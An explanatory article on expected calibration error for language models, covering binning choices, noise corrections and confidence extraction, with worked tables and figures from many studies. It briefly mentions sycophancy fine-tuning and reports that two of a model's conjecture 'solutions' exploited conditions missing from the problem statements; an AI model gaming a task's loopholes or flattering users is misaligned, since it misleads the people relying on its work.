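# Expected calibration error for language models: best-option and whole-answer-set versions, and how bins and thresholds change the result

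## What does expected calibration error measure?

Expected calibration error (ECE) is a single number that measures how far a model's confidence differs from how often the model is right. Confidence is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that an answer is right. The model may give this estimate itself, or an evaluator may derive it from the model's output. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.7 should be right.

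Accuracy alone is not enough to decide which answers to trust. Suppose a clinic lets a model answer questions when its confidence is above a cut-off and sends the rest to a doctor. A cut-off of 0.9 is useful as a probability only if answers with confidence near 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Checking this takes many answers with similar confidence, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Calibration is therefore a property of a group of answers.

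### The formula

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the ideal as an equation:

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Ŷ is the answer the model picks, Y is the right answer and P̂ is the confidence. Among all answers with confidence p, in other words, a share p is right. No finite test can verify this directly, because confidence can take any value in the range. A test of 100 questions may contain exactly one answer with confidence 0.7312, and the accuracy at that value is then either 0 or 1. The usual way round the problem is to put predictions with similar confidence into groups, called bins, and to compare averages within each:

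$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

M is the number of bins, and n is the total number of predictions. B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, and |B_m| is the number of predictions in that set. acc(B_m) is the share of them that are right, and conf(B_m) is their mean confidence. Because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference, confidence that is 0.2 too high counts the same as confidence that is 0.2 too low. The fraction |B_m|/n weights each bin by its share of the predictions.

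### A table worked by hand

Take an invented model that answers 100 questions, and divide the confidence range into four bins of equal width.

| Confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 10 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.25–0.50 | 20 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.000 |
| 0.50–0.75 | 30 | 0.65 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
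| 0.75–1.00 | 40 | 0.90 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 |
| Total | 100 | 0.655 | 54 | 0.54 | | 1.00 | **0.135** |

The ECE is 0.135, which means the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 13.5 percentage points on average. Some papers report this as 0.135 and others as 13.5.

Subtracting overall accuracy from overall confidence in the bottom row gives 0.655 − 0.54 = 0.115. This is smaller than the ECE because the model's underconfidence in the lowest bin offsets some of its overconfidence elsewhere. To prevent this offsetting between bins, ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap. Offsetting can still happen within a bin, which is one reason the choice of bins affects the result.

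A reliability diagram plots the same table, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. This model's four points are (0.20, 0.30), (0.40, 0.40), (0.65, 0.50) and (0.90, 0.70). Perfect calibration would put all of them on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The lowest-confidence point lies above the diagonal, which means underconfidence, the next lies on it, and the other two fall below it, which means overconfidence. The vertical distance from each point to the diagonal is the gap in the table. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only three answers.

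There are two common relatives of ECE. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\sqrt{0.10\times0.10^2+0.20\times0^2+0.30\times0.15^2+0.40\times0.20^2}=\sqrt{0.02375}\approx0.154$$

Squaring gives large gaps more influence, so the RMS error is never smaller than ECE on the same bins. The two are equal only when all the gaps are equal. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) define both and consider the RMS version better grounded in theory, though less widely used. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.20. Guo and colleagues recommend it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. MCE ignores bin size, so a nearly empty bin can determine the result.

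### Where a language model's confidence comes from

The formula requires a confidence score for each prediction. An image classifier outputs a probability for every class, but a language model produces text, so evaluators use several methods to get a probability from it. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) sorts the methods that need no extra training into four kinds: token probability, self-evaluation, stated confidence and agreement among samples.

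For multiple-choice questions, the simplest source of a confidence score is the probability the model assigns to an option's letter. The prompt lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and ends with "Answer:". The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose A gets 0.04, B gets 0.72, C gets 0.04 and other tokens share the remaining 0.20. The evaluator divides each letter's probability by the letters' total of 0.80 so that the results sum to one, which makes the confidence in B 0.90. The prompt has to include the options because otherwise, as Kadavath and colleagues explain, the model spreads probability over different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

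Small details of the prompt can change ECE considerably. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested the space between "Answer:" and the answer letter both as the end of the prompt and as part of the letter's token. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, attaching the space to the letter cut the ECE of Google's small model Gemma 3 4B from 7.40 to 1.74 percentage points, while accuracy rose by less than two points. Most of the 15 models improved, but the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rose from 3.91 to 4.87.

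An evaluator can use the probability of "True" as the confidence for answers of any form. The model first writes an answer. The evaluator then shows it the question and that answer in a second prompt, and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. Kadavath and colleagues call the probability of the "True" option P(True). In their experiments, it stayed around 0.5 and was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples, but its calibration improved when they added some. The evaluator also has to decide which tokens count as "True". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of common variants, including capitalised forms and forms with a leading space.

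Both of these methods need token probabilities, which many commercial providers withhold, but a model can always be asked to state its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models for an answer from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, and told them that 25 meant a pure guess. The stated probabilities can cluster. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst score in the study, put nearly all its answers either near 25 or between 80 and 100. *ConfidenceBench* also cautions that stated probabilities may partly reflect how a model follows instructions, or how the prompt frames the request, rather than what the model knows.

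Confidence can also be measured by agreement among repeated samples, which requires neither token probabilities nor a number stated by the model. The evaluator asks the same question several times with random sampling and uses the share of replies that match the most common one as the confidence. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) drew ten single-letter answers per question, so seven Bs would give B a confidence of 0.7. Ten samples allow only multiples of 0.1, and with four options and ten usable replies, the most common answer always gets at least 0.3.

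Confidence scores extracted in different ways aren't interchangeable, even for the same model and the same answers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held the answers of five open models on four question sets fixed and changed only the text before each answer when measuring its token probability, using the geometric mean for answers of several tokens. The average confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. An ECE figure therefore depends on both the model and the way its confidence was extracted, and is hard to interpret if a report omits the latter.

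### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A model that gets 95 out of 100 questions right but gives every answer a confidence of 0.60 is accurate but badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.35.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still often be wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

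Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of their exact values. A model that gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.95 discriminates perfectly, but if only half its answers are right, its ECE with a single bin from 0.9 to 1 is 0.47.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For the invented model above, suppose every answer has its bin's mean confidence. The 54 right and 46 wrong answers form 2,484 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 1,293 pairs and ties in 678, so the AUROC is (1,293 + 339) / 2,484, or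 about 0.66.

Replacing the four confidences 0.20, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90 with the accuracies 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70 lowers the ECE on these hundred answers from 0.135 to zero. The AUROC doesn't change, because the answers stay in the same order. Grimbly points out more generally that any strictly increasing adjustment of confidence leaves AUROC unchanged. Recalibrating this way can make a probability easier to interpret, but it cannot help anyone pick out the wrong answers.

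An experiment in mathematics shows that a real model can have one of these two properties without the other. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to prove or disprove them. An audit left 87 problems, of which the model had settled nine. Confidence here is a forecast of success made before the model has an answer, but calibration error is calculated the same way.

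| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast | Share settled | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

The ECE is 0.513, which is very bad. The mean forecast exceeds the success rate in all five bins, so the ECE equals the overall mean forecast of 0.617 minus the overall success rate of 0.103, apart from rounding. No forecast on this list could go below 0.5, so with nine successes the ECE had to be at least about 0.40. But the model drew up the list itself, as problems it was more likely than not to settle, so this minimum also reflects its overconfidence. The MCE is 0.900 but depends on a single problem, which illustrates the weakness of that measure.

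The forecasts ranked the problems much better than they estimated the probability of success. AUROC was 0.714, and the success rate was 23.5% for the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 0.75, compared with 7.1% for the other 70. A mathematician could use these forecasts to decide which problems should get computing time, provided she didn't treat them as actual probabilities.

Accuracy and calibration are separate ideas, but ECE depends partly on accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. If its accuracy is a, its ECE is |a − q|. Of two models that are always 100% confident, one that is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0.10, and one that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.40. This dependence on accuracy is a serious problem when people use ECE to compare models.

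ConfidenceBench relies mainly on another measure, the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins, but it reflects both calibration and discrimination without separating them. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that their most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score matches that of the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, to three decimals (0.103). The stronger evidence is that five of the 15 models scored worse than a guesser who always gives 25% confidence.

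### Where the measure came from, and what it leaves open

*Binary Classifier Calibration* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014) introduced ECE and MCE for classifiers that predict a yes-or-no outcome. Later authors usually cite the team's 2015 paper, *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. Naeini and colleagues sorted the predicted probabilities of "yes" into ten bins and compared each bin's mean with the actual share of yeses. Guo and colleagues applied the measure to neural networks with many classes, using only the probability of the class that the network ranked first. Their finding that modern networks were overconfident made ECE the standard measure.

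Reports on new language models still don't routinely include expected calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public documentation of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figure in any of them.

The move from two classes to many was an interpretation. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, note that the 2015 definition was ambiguous both about how to form the bins and about what to do with more than two classes. Anyone who computes an ECE for a language model has to settle the following:

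- Which predictions count. An evaluator can score only the option that the model ranks first or every option in a fixed answer set, and can leave out probabilities below some threshold. Unusable replies need a rule too. ConfidenceBench scores a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because dropping refusals would flatter models that decline the hard questions.
- How to bin them. ConfidenceBench uses ten bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues use ten with equal numbers of predictions, and Grimbly uses 15 of the latter kind.
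- What counts as right. Two of ChatGPT's solutions in the conjecture study exploited conditions missing from the problem statements. On the 92 problems that were open when the model made its forecasts, accepting those two gives an ECE of 0.495 and an AUROC of 0.660. Rejecting them gives 0.517 and 0.718, with not one forecast changed.
- Which norm to use, meaning how to combine the gaps into one number. For the invented model, averaging them gives 0.135, the root mean square gives 0.154 and the maximum gives 0.20.

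## How do the bins change the number?

Merging two bins can lower expected calibration error but never raise it. The invented model's hundred answers gave an ECE of 0.135 in four bins. If the evaluator joins the bins in pairs, so that one covers 0 to 0.5 and the other 0.5 to 1, the ECE is still 0.135. With a single bin, it drops to 0.115 because gaps in opposite directions now offset each other.

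Wide bins tend to make ECE too low. Narrower bins can reduce that error, but if a bin holds few answers, its accuracy depends largely on chance, which tends to make ECE too high. An evaluator can't count on the two errors to cancel.

### Cancellation inside wide bins

Suppose a bin covers confidence from 0.9 to 1. Half of its answers have confidence 0.91 and are always right, and the other half have confidence 0.99 and are right 90% of the time. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the gap is zero. If the bin is split at 0.95, the lower half has a gap of 0.09 (1 − 0.91), as does the upper half (0.99 − 0.90), so the ECE is 0.09. Anyone who relies on the top scores would expect one error per hundred answers at 0.99 confidence, but this model makes ten.

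The triangle inequality explains both examples. Let the two parts of a bin hold shares w₁ and w₂ of its answers, with signed gaps g₁ and g₂ (accuracy minus confidence). Then

$$|w_1g_1+w_2g_2|\;\le\;w_1|g_1|+w_2|g_2|$$

The left side is the gap of the whole bin, and the right side is the combined contribution of its parts after the split. The two sides differ only when one part is overconfident and the other underconfident. Going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins therefore can't lower the ECE on a given set of answers, because every old boundary stays in place, but going from 10 to 15 can, because some boundaries move.

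Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved more generally that with unlimited data, the binned error is never larger than the true error, whatever the bins. But for any choice of bins, they also construct an artificial case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49, by making the model overconfident in half of each bin and underconfident in the other half. No finite amount of test data can rule out such a case unless we assume that accuracy changes smoothly with confidence.

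Kumar and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They recalibrated it on 20,000 images, used another 5,000 to choose bins with equal numbers of images, and measured the error on the remaining 25,000. Fifteen bins gave an RMS calibration error of about 0.02, and finer bins gave at least twice that. They take this as evidence that earlier papers reported calibration errors that were too low, but some of the rise may come from noise, which also increases with the number of bins.

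### Noise in small bins

If every answer had its own bin, an answer with confidence 0.7 would have a gap of 0.3 if it were right and 0.7 if it were wrong. A perfectly calibrated model gets 70% of these answers right, so their average gap would be 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The model would have a very high ECE despite being perfectly calibrated.

With more answers per bin the effect shrinks at a predictable rate. Let a bin hold n answers, all with confidence p, each of which is right with probability p independently of the others. The share of right answers then has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1−p)/n). For a reasonably large n its distribution is close to normal, and the average absolute deviation of a normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected gap of this perfectly calibrated bin is therefore

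$$E\,|\text{acc}-p|\;\approx\;\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n}}$$

At p = 0.7 and n = 20 this is √(0.42/62.8), or about 0.08. (The exact binomial calculation gives 0.080 and the approximation 0.082.) At n = 250 it is about 0.02. Some other values:

| Confidence | 20 answers | 100 answers | 250 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.089 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
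| 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

Halving the noise in a bin's accuracy takes four times as many answers. ECE averages the sizes of the gaps between accuracy and confidence, so this noise raises ECE even when the model is perfectly calibrated. If such a model answers 1,000 questions with confidence near 0.7, its expected ECE is about 0.02 with four bins of 250 answers and about 0.08 with fifty bins of 20.

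The inflation is largest for the best-calibrated models. If a bin holds 250 answers and its true gap is 0.20, chance moves the measured gap a few hundredths up or down, and these movements average out. When the true gap is zero, a deviation in either direction counts as a positive gap, so the deviations can't cancel.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They took the distribution of confidence from a real image classifier and generated right and wrong answers so that calibration was perfect. Across a million simulated tests of 200 answers each, estimates with 15 equal-width bins were systematically large, although the true error was zero. In other simulations, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated model could still be two percentage points too high with 5,000 answers. With 200 answers, a measured error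 of 12% could correspond to a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed. These figures are root-mean-square (RMS) errors, but the same mechanism biases ECE.

They also found that, if an evaluator accepts a 5% risk of wrongly calling a calibrated model miscalibrated, detecting a calibration error of two percentage points takes more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, only errors above ten points were reliably detectable. Many question sets for language models have around a thousand questions, so an ECE of 0.03 on one of them may not be evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

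An evaluator can estimate the noise level for a particular model by simulation. The evaluator keeps the model's confidences but marks each answer right or wrong at random, using its confidence as the probability that it is right, and then computes the ECE in the usual way. Repeating this a few hundred times shows what ECE values a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get on a test of the same size.

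Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test, but also depends on the distribution of confidence and on how miscalibrated the model is, which is the quantity being measured. A fixed convention such as 10 or 15 bins therefore can't be right for every test. In one of their simulations, the best number for perfectly calibrated models was four or fewer.

### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

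The placement of the bin boundaries matters as much as their number, especially when most confidences are near 1. In a set of 1,000 answers, suppose that, as before, 450 have confidence 0.91 and are all correct, and 450 have confidence 0.99 with 405 correct. The other 100 are spread evenly over confidences of 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, and accuracy equals confidence at each value.

With ten equal-width bins, the top bin holds 900 answers whose gaps cancel. Five of the lower bins hold the remaining answers and have no gaps, and the other four are empty, so the ECE is 0. Ten equal-mass bins hold 100 answers each. The lowest holds all the spread-out answers, four hold only answers at 0.91, four hold only answers at 0.99, and one holds equal numbers of both, so its gaps cancel. The eight bins with a single confidence value each have a gap of 0.09 and a weight of 0.1, so the ECE is 0.072.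 The error with each confidence value kept separate is 0.081, so the equal-mass result is much closer.

Equal-width binning also produces noisy estimates in bins with few answers, such as twenty, though the small weight of these bins limits their effect on ECE.

In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins had the smaller bias for all three binned estimators they tried. The advantage was clearest where confidences were concentrated near 1 and smaller on ImageNet, where they were more spread out. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal-mass bins for language models for this reason. It uses at least five bins and otherwise sets the number by the Sturges rule, which takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers, adds one, and rounds up. For 1,000 answers, that gives 11 bins of about 91 answers each. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated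 bin of that size with confidence near 0.7 still has an expected gap of almost 0.04.

Language models that state their confidence in words tend to repeat a few numbers, a difficulty that image classifiers don't have. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68%. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

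Equal-mass binning works poorly when many answers share the same confidence. If 42% of answers have confidence 0.95, at least three of ten equal-mass bins contain only those answers, and which answer goes into which bin may depend on the order of the rows in the file. Splitting tied answers this way can't reveal hidden miscalibration, because they all have the same confidence, but it can add noise. Software that keeps tied answers together avoids this, but produces fewer bins, of unequal size. Equal-mass bins did better in the simulations, but those used smooth distributions of confidence, so the result may not hold for stated confidences.

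With ten equal-width bins, a confidence of 0.90 lies exactly on a boundary, and definitions differ on whether it belongs in the lower or upper bin. Suppose 300 answers have confidence 0.90 and are right 80% of the time, while another 300 have confidence 0.95 and are all right. In separate bins, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.075. In one bin, mean confidence is 0.925 and accuracy is 0.90, so the ECE is 0.025. The boundary rule changes the ECE threefold in this example, yet few papers report which rule they use. Boundary values can be common; in Dai and Wang's experiments, Llama 4 Maverick's most frequent reply was 90, which it gave on 36% of questions.

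In their own comparison, on 1,000 MMLU questions with ten bins, GPT-5.2 had an ECE of 0.082 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with equal-mass bins. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 0.115 and 0.078. Equal-mass bins gave the lower ECE for both models but the higher one in the invented example, so there is no simple rule for converting one type of figure into the other. When a model uses only a couple of dozen confidence values, a more natural choice is one bin for each value. Errors at different confidence values then can't cancel within a bin, and the only remaining problem is noise, mostly in the values the model rarely uses.

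### Corrections for noise and other ways to choose bins

The expected noise can be estimated and subtracted. Kumar and colleagues studied a correction that meteorologists had developed for weather forecasts. It works on squared gaps, because the expected square of a measured gap is the square of the true gap plus the sampling variance of the accuracy. In a bin of n answers with accuracy a, the estimate of this variance is a(1−a)/(n−1). The evaluator subtracts it from the squared gap, averages over the bins by weight as usual and takes the square root at the end. For the invented model with 100 answers:

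| Confidence | Answers | Accuracy | Squared gap | Estimated variance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.25 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.0100 | 0.0233 | −0.0133 |
| 0.25–0.50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.0000 | 0.0126 | −0.0126 |
| 0.50–0.75 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.0225 | 0.0086 | 0.0139 |
| 0.75–1.00 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.0400 | 0.0054 | 0.0346 |

The weighted average of the last column is 0.0142, and its square root is 0.119. The uncorrected RMS error was 0.154, so we would expect noise to account for about a fifth of it. The gap of 0.10 in the lowest bin, which looked like underconfidence, is smaller than the gap that chance typically produces with ten answers.

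The method allows negative differences. In a perfectly calibrated bin, the difference is sometimes above zero and sometimes below, and averages zero. For a well-calibrated model, the total can also be negative, in which case it has no real square root. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a given precision, the number of answers needed grows with the square root of the number of bins for the corrected estimate, and in proportion to the number of bins for the uncorrected one. Going from 10 bins to 1,000 thus multiplies the number of answers needed by about 10 instead of 100. The proof covers only squared gaps. For ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, they offer a correction that did well in their experiments but has no guarantee. Neither correction recovers errors that cancel inside a bin.

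Roelofs and colleagues use the data to choose the number of bins. Their monotonic sweep starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next higher-confidence bin, then goes back one step. They assume that a sensible model's accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises, so they treat a fall as a sign that the bins are too small and the estimates noisy.

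For example, twelve answers in order of rising confidence might be wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong, and then seven right. Two bins of six have accuracies of 0.50 and 1. Three bins of four have accuracies of 0.50, 0.75 and 1. Four bins of three have accuracies of 0.67, 0.33, 1 and 1. Because accuracy falls between the first and second of these four bins, the sweep uses three bins to compute the calibration error.

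The method's inventors tested it on simulated data for which they could calculate the true error. They fitted two smooth curves to the outputs of each of ten image classifiers, one for the distribution of confidence and one for accuracy as a function of confidence, and calculated the true error from these curves. They then drew 1,000 artificial data sets from each pair of curves and compared every estimator's results with the true error. The sweep's average absolute bias was about a third lower than that of the variance correction. With perfectly calibrated models, the variance correction did better because the sweep chose too many bins.

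They also used the estimators to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten classifiers. With the sweep they chose the best method for seven classifiers, and with the standard binned error for three (the paper's "70% versus 30%"). Those three were among the seven, so the whole difference comes from four classifiers. They judged which method was best from fitted curves that assume accuracy rises with confidence, which favours estimators that make the same assumption. The result is encouraging but small, and it concerns images. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) has since applied the sweep to language models, using it for all its calibration measurements.

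*TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) chooses the bin boundaries that minimise the squared difference between each outcome (1 or 0) and the accuracy of its bin, on the condition that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Without this condition, the best solution would be one bin per answer. An old algorithm finds the bins. It starts with each answer in its own bin and merges two neighbouring bins whenever the one with higher confidence has lower accuracy, until no such pair is left.

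For the same twelve answers, the first, which is wrong, stays in its own bin with an accuracy of 0. The next four merge into a bin with an accuracy of 0.50, and the last seven form a bin with an accuracy of 1. A bin with one answer provides little evidence about calibration, so Matsubara and colleagues add limits on bin size. In their experiments, every bin has to hold between a twentieth and a fifth of the data, which gives between 5 and 20 bins. On a set of satellite images, the limits raised the total squared error only slightly, from 0.040 to 0.042, compared with 0.048 for ten equal-mass bins.

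"Optimal" here means the closest fit to the observed outcomes, not the most accurate calibration error. The algorithm uses data on which answers were right to place the bin boundaries, so it can group answers that were right or wrong by chance, and a perfectly calibrated model may then appear to have gaps between confidence and accuracy. Kumar and colleagues avoided this by choosing their bins on separate data. The abbreviation "TCE" stands for test-based calibration error in Matsubara's paper, true calibration error in Roelofs's and top-label calibration error in Kumar's.

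Smoothing removes bin boundaries altogether. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a case in which boundaries do the most harm. A model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, and half of its answers are right, so its ECE is zero. If the confidence of the wrong answers falls by a tiny amount, such as 0.0001, and that of the right answers rises by the same amount, each of the two values belongs to answers that are all wrong or all right, and the true ECE jumps to nearly 0.5. The binned ECE is about 0 with an odd number of equal-width bins, because both values fall in the middle bin, and about 0.5 with an even number, because a boundary at 0.5 separates them.

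Their smoothed version works in these steps:

1. Convert each confidence p into log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), so that added noise can't push it below 0 or above 1.
2. Pick an answer at random and add a small random number to its log-odds.
3. Estimate the accuracy at that point as a weighted average over all answers, in which nearby answers count more.
4. Take the gap between this accuracy and the confidence at that point, and average over many draws.

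In the artificial case, the smoothed error stays near zero unless the added noise is very large. It is debatable whether zero is right, since the true ECE is almost 0.5, but a measure that ignores differences of 0.0001 in confidence is surely more useful in practice. The evaluator still has to choose the size of the added noise, which has the same role as the bin width.

On real image classifiers, the number of bins made little difference. Chidambaram and colleagues varied it from 1 to 100 on ImageNet and two smaller image sets, and binned ECE stayed close to the smoothed version. They suggest that ordinary randomness in data and training keeps real models away from the pathological cases. This is good evidence for large image sets with finely varying confidences. But stated confidences that cluster at 90, 95 and 100 are much closer to the artificial case, and a test with 1,000 questions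 is much noisier than one with tens of thousands of images.

### Do the rankings change?

Changing the bins matters more when it reorders the models, as it sometimes did in older work on image classifiers. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared recalibrated versions of one family of classifiers on ImageNet. Plotted against the error rate, ECE fell almost on a straight line, but whether the line sloped up or down depended on the number of bins. The same data could therefore suggest that more accurate models were better calibrated or that they were worse calibrated.

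The cause is noise that depends on accuracy. For a bin with n answers, Minderer and colleagues show that sampling raises the expected squared gap by

$$\frac{1}{n}\bigl(\text{Var}[A]+\text{Var}[C]-2\,\text{Cov}[A,C]\bigr)$$

A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence. Var[A] is 0.25 in a bin with 50% accuracy and 0.09 in one with 90%. The covariance term lowers the noise further if confidence separates right from wrong answers within the bin. More bins mean a smaller n in each, which inflates ECE for every model, but more for the less accurate ones. Minderer and colleagues' main results used 100 equal-mass bins on 40,000 images, or 400 per bin. A perfectly calibrated bin of that size at confidence 0.8 has an expected gap of 0.016, and some of the recalibrated models had an ECE of only 0.018. When true differences are that small, the choice of bins could easily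 change how the models rank. The set of models that no other model beat on both accuracy and ECE rarely changed, which is why they advise looking at the two together.

Changing the type of bin can also reorder models. Matsubara and colleagues trained five simple classifiers on a data set of web pages in which one class was rare. A small neural network ranked fourth with ten equal-width bins (ECE 0.0090) and first with ten equal-mass bins (ECE 0.0018). Most predictions had fallen into a single equal-width bin, so the equal-width ECE was little more than a comparison of overall averages.

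Recent checks on language models are more reassuring. Dai and Wang computed ECE for three confidence scales with 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins on MMLU:

| Model | Scale | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–50 | 0.078 | 0.082 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.089 |
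| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–50 | 0.105 | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 |

The 0–20 scale has the lowest ECE and the 0–100 scale the highest in every column, and GPT-5.2 has a lower ECE than Llama 4 Maverick on every scale. The ECE values are less stable than these rankings. GPT-5.2's ECE on the usual 0–100 scale rises by 24% from 10 to 20 bins, although the paper's text gives the largest change as about 13%.

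Changing the type of bin can also shrink the difference between two scales without changing which one does better. With equal-width bins, the 0–20 scale improves each model's ECE by about 0.03 over the 0–100 scale. With equal-mass bins, it improves both by only 0.003, which could easily be chance on 1,000 questions. The claim that the 0–20 scale improves ECE therefore depends heavily on the type of bin. Dai and Wang's main argument for the scale is unaffected because it uses a measure of discrimination that doesn't involve these bins.

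*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports a similar check for Laya, a model that attaches confidence scores to its decisions. It compares the published scores on 1,065 items with two corrected versions. One uses temperature scaling, which adjusts how extreme the scores are with a single number, and the other uses isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. The figures are averages over several groups of items.

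| Bins | Published | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal-width | 0.133 | 0.065 | 0.096 |
| 10 equal-width | 0.143 | 0.073 | 0.108 |
| 15 equal-width | 0.149 | 0.085 | 0.111 |
| 20 equal-width | 0.156 | 0.090 | 0.116 |
| 10 equal-mass | 0.141 | 0.091 | 0.105 |

Temperature scaling has the lowest ECE under all five rules. But its ECE rises by 38% when the number of bins goes from 5 to 20, while the ECE of the published scores rises by 17%. We would expect this pattern from noise, which inflates the ECE of the best-calibrated scores most. Temperature scaling's lead over isotonic regression also shrinks from 0.035 with ten equal-width bins to 0.014 with ten equal-mass bins. We can safely conclude that both corrections beat the published scores, but it is less certain which correction is better.

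Other studies from 2026 report the same stability in less detail. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, other rules for choosing the number of bins led to the same conclusions on tests of at least 500 questions. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, which studies models that label every part of an image, found the same ranking of methods with 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins.

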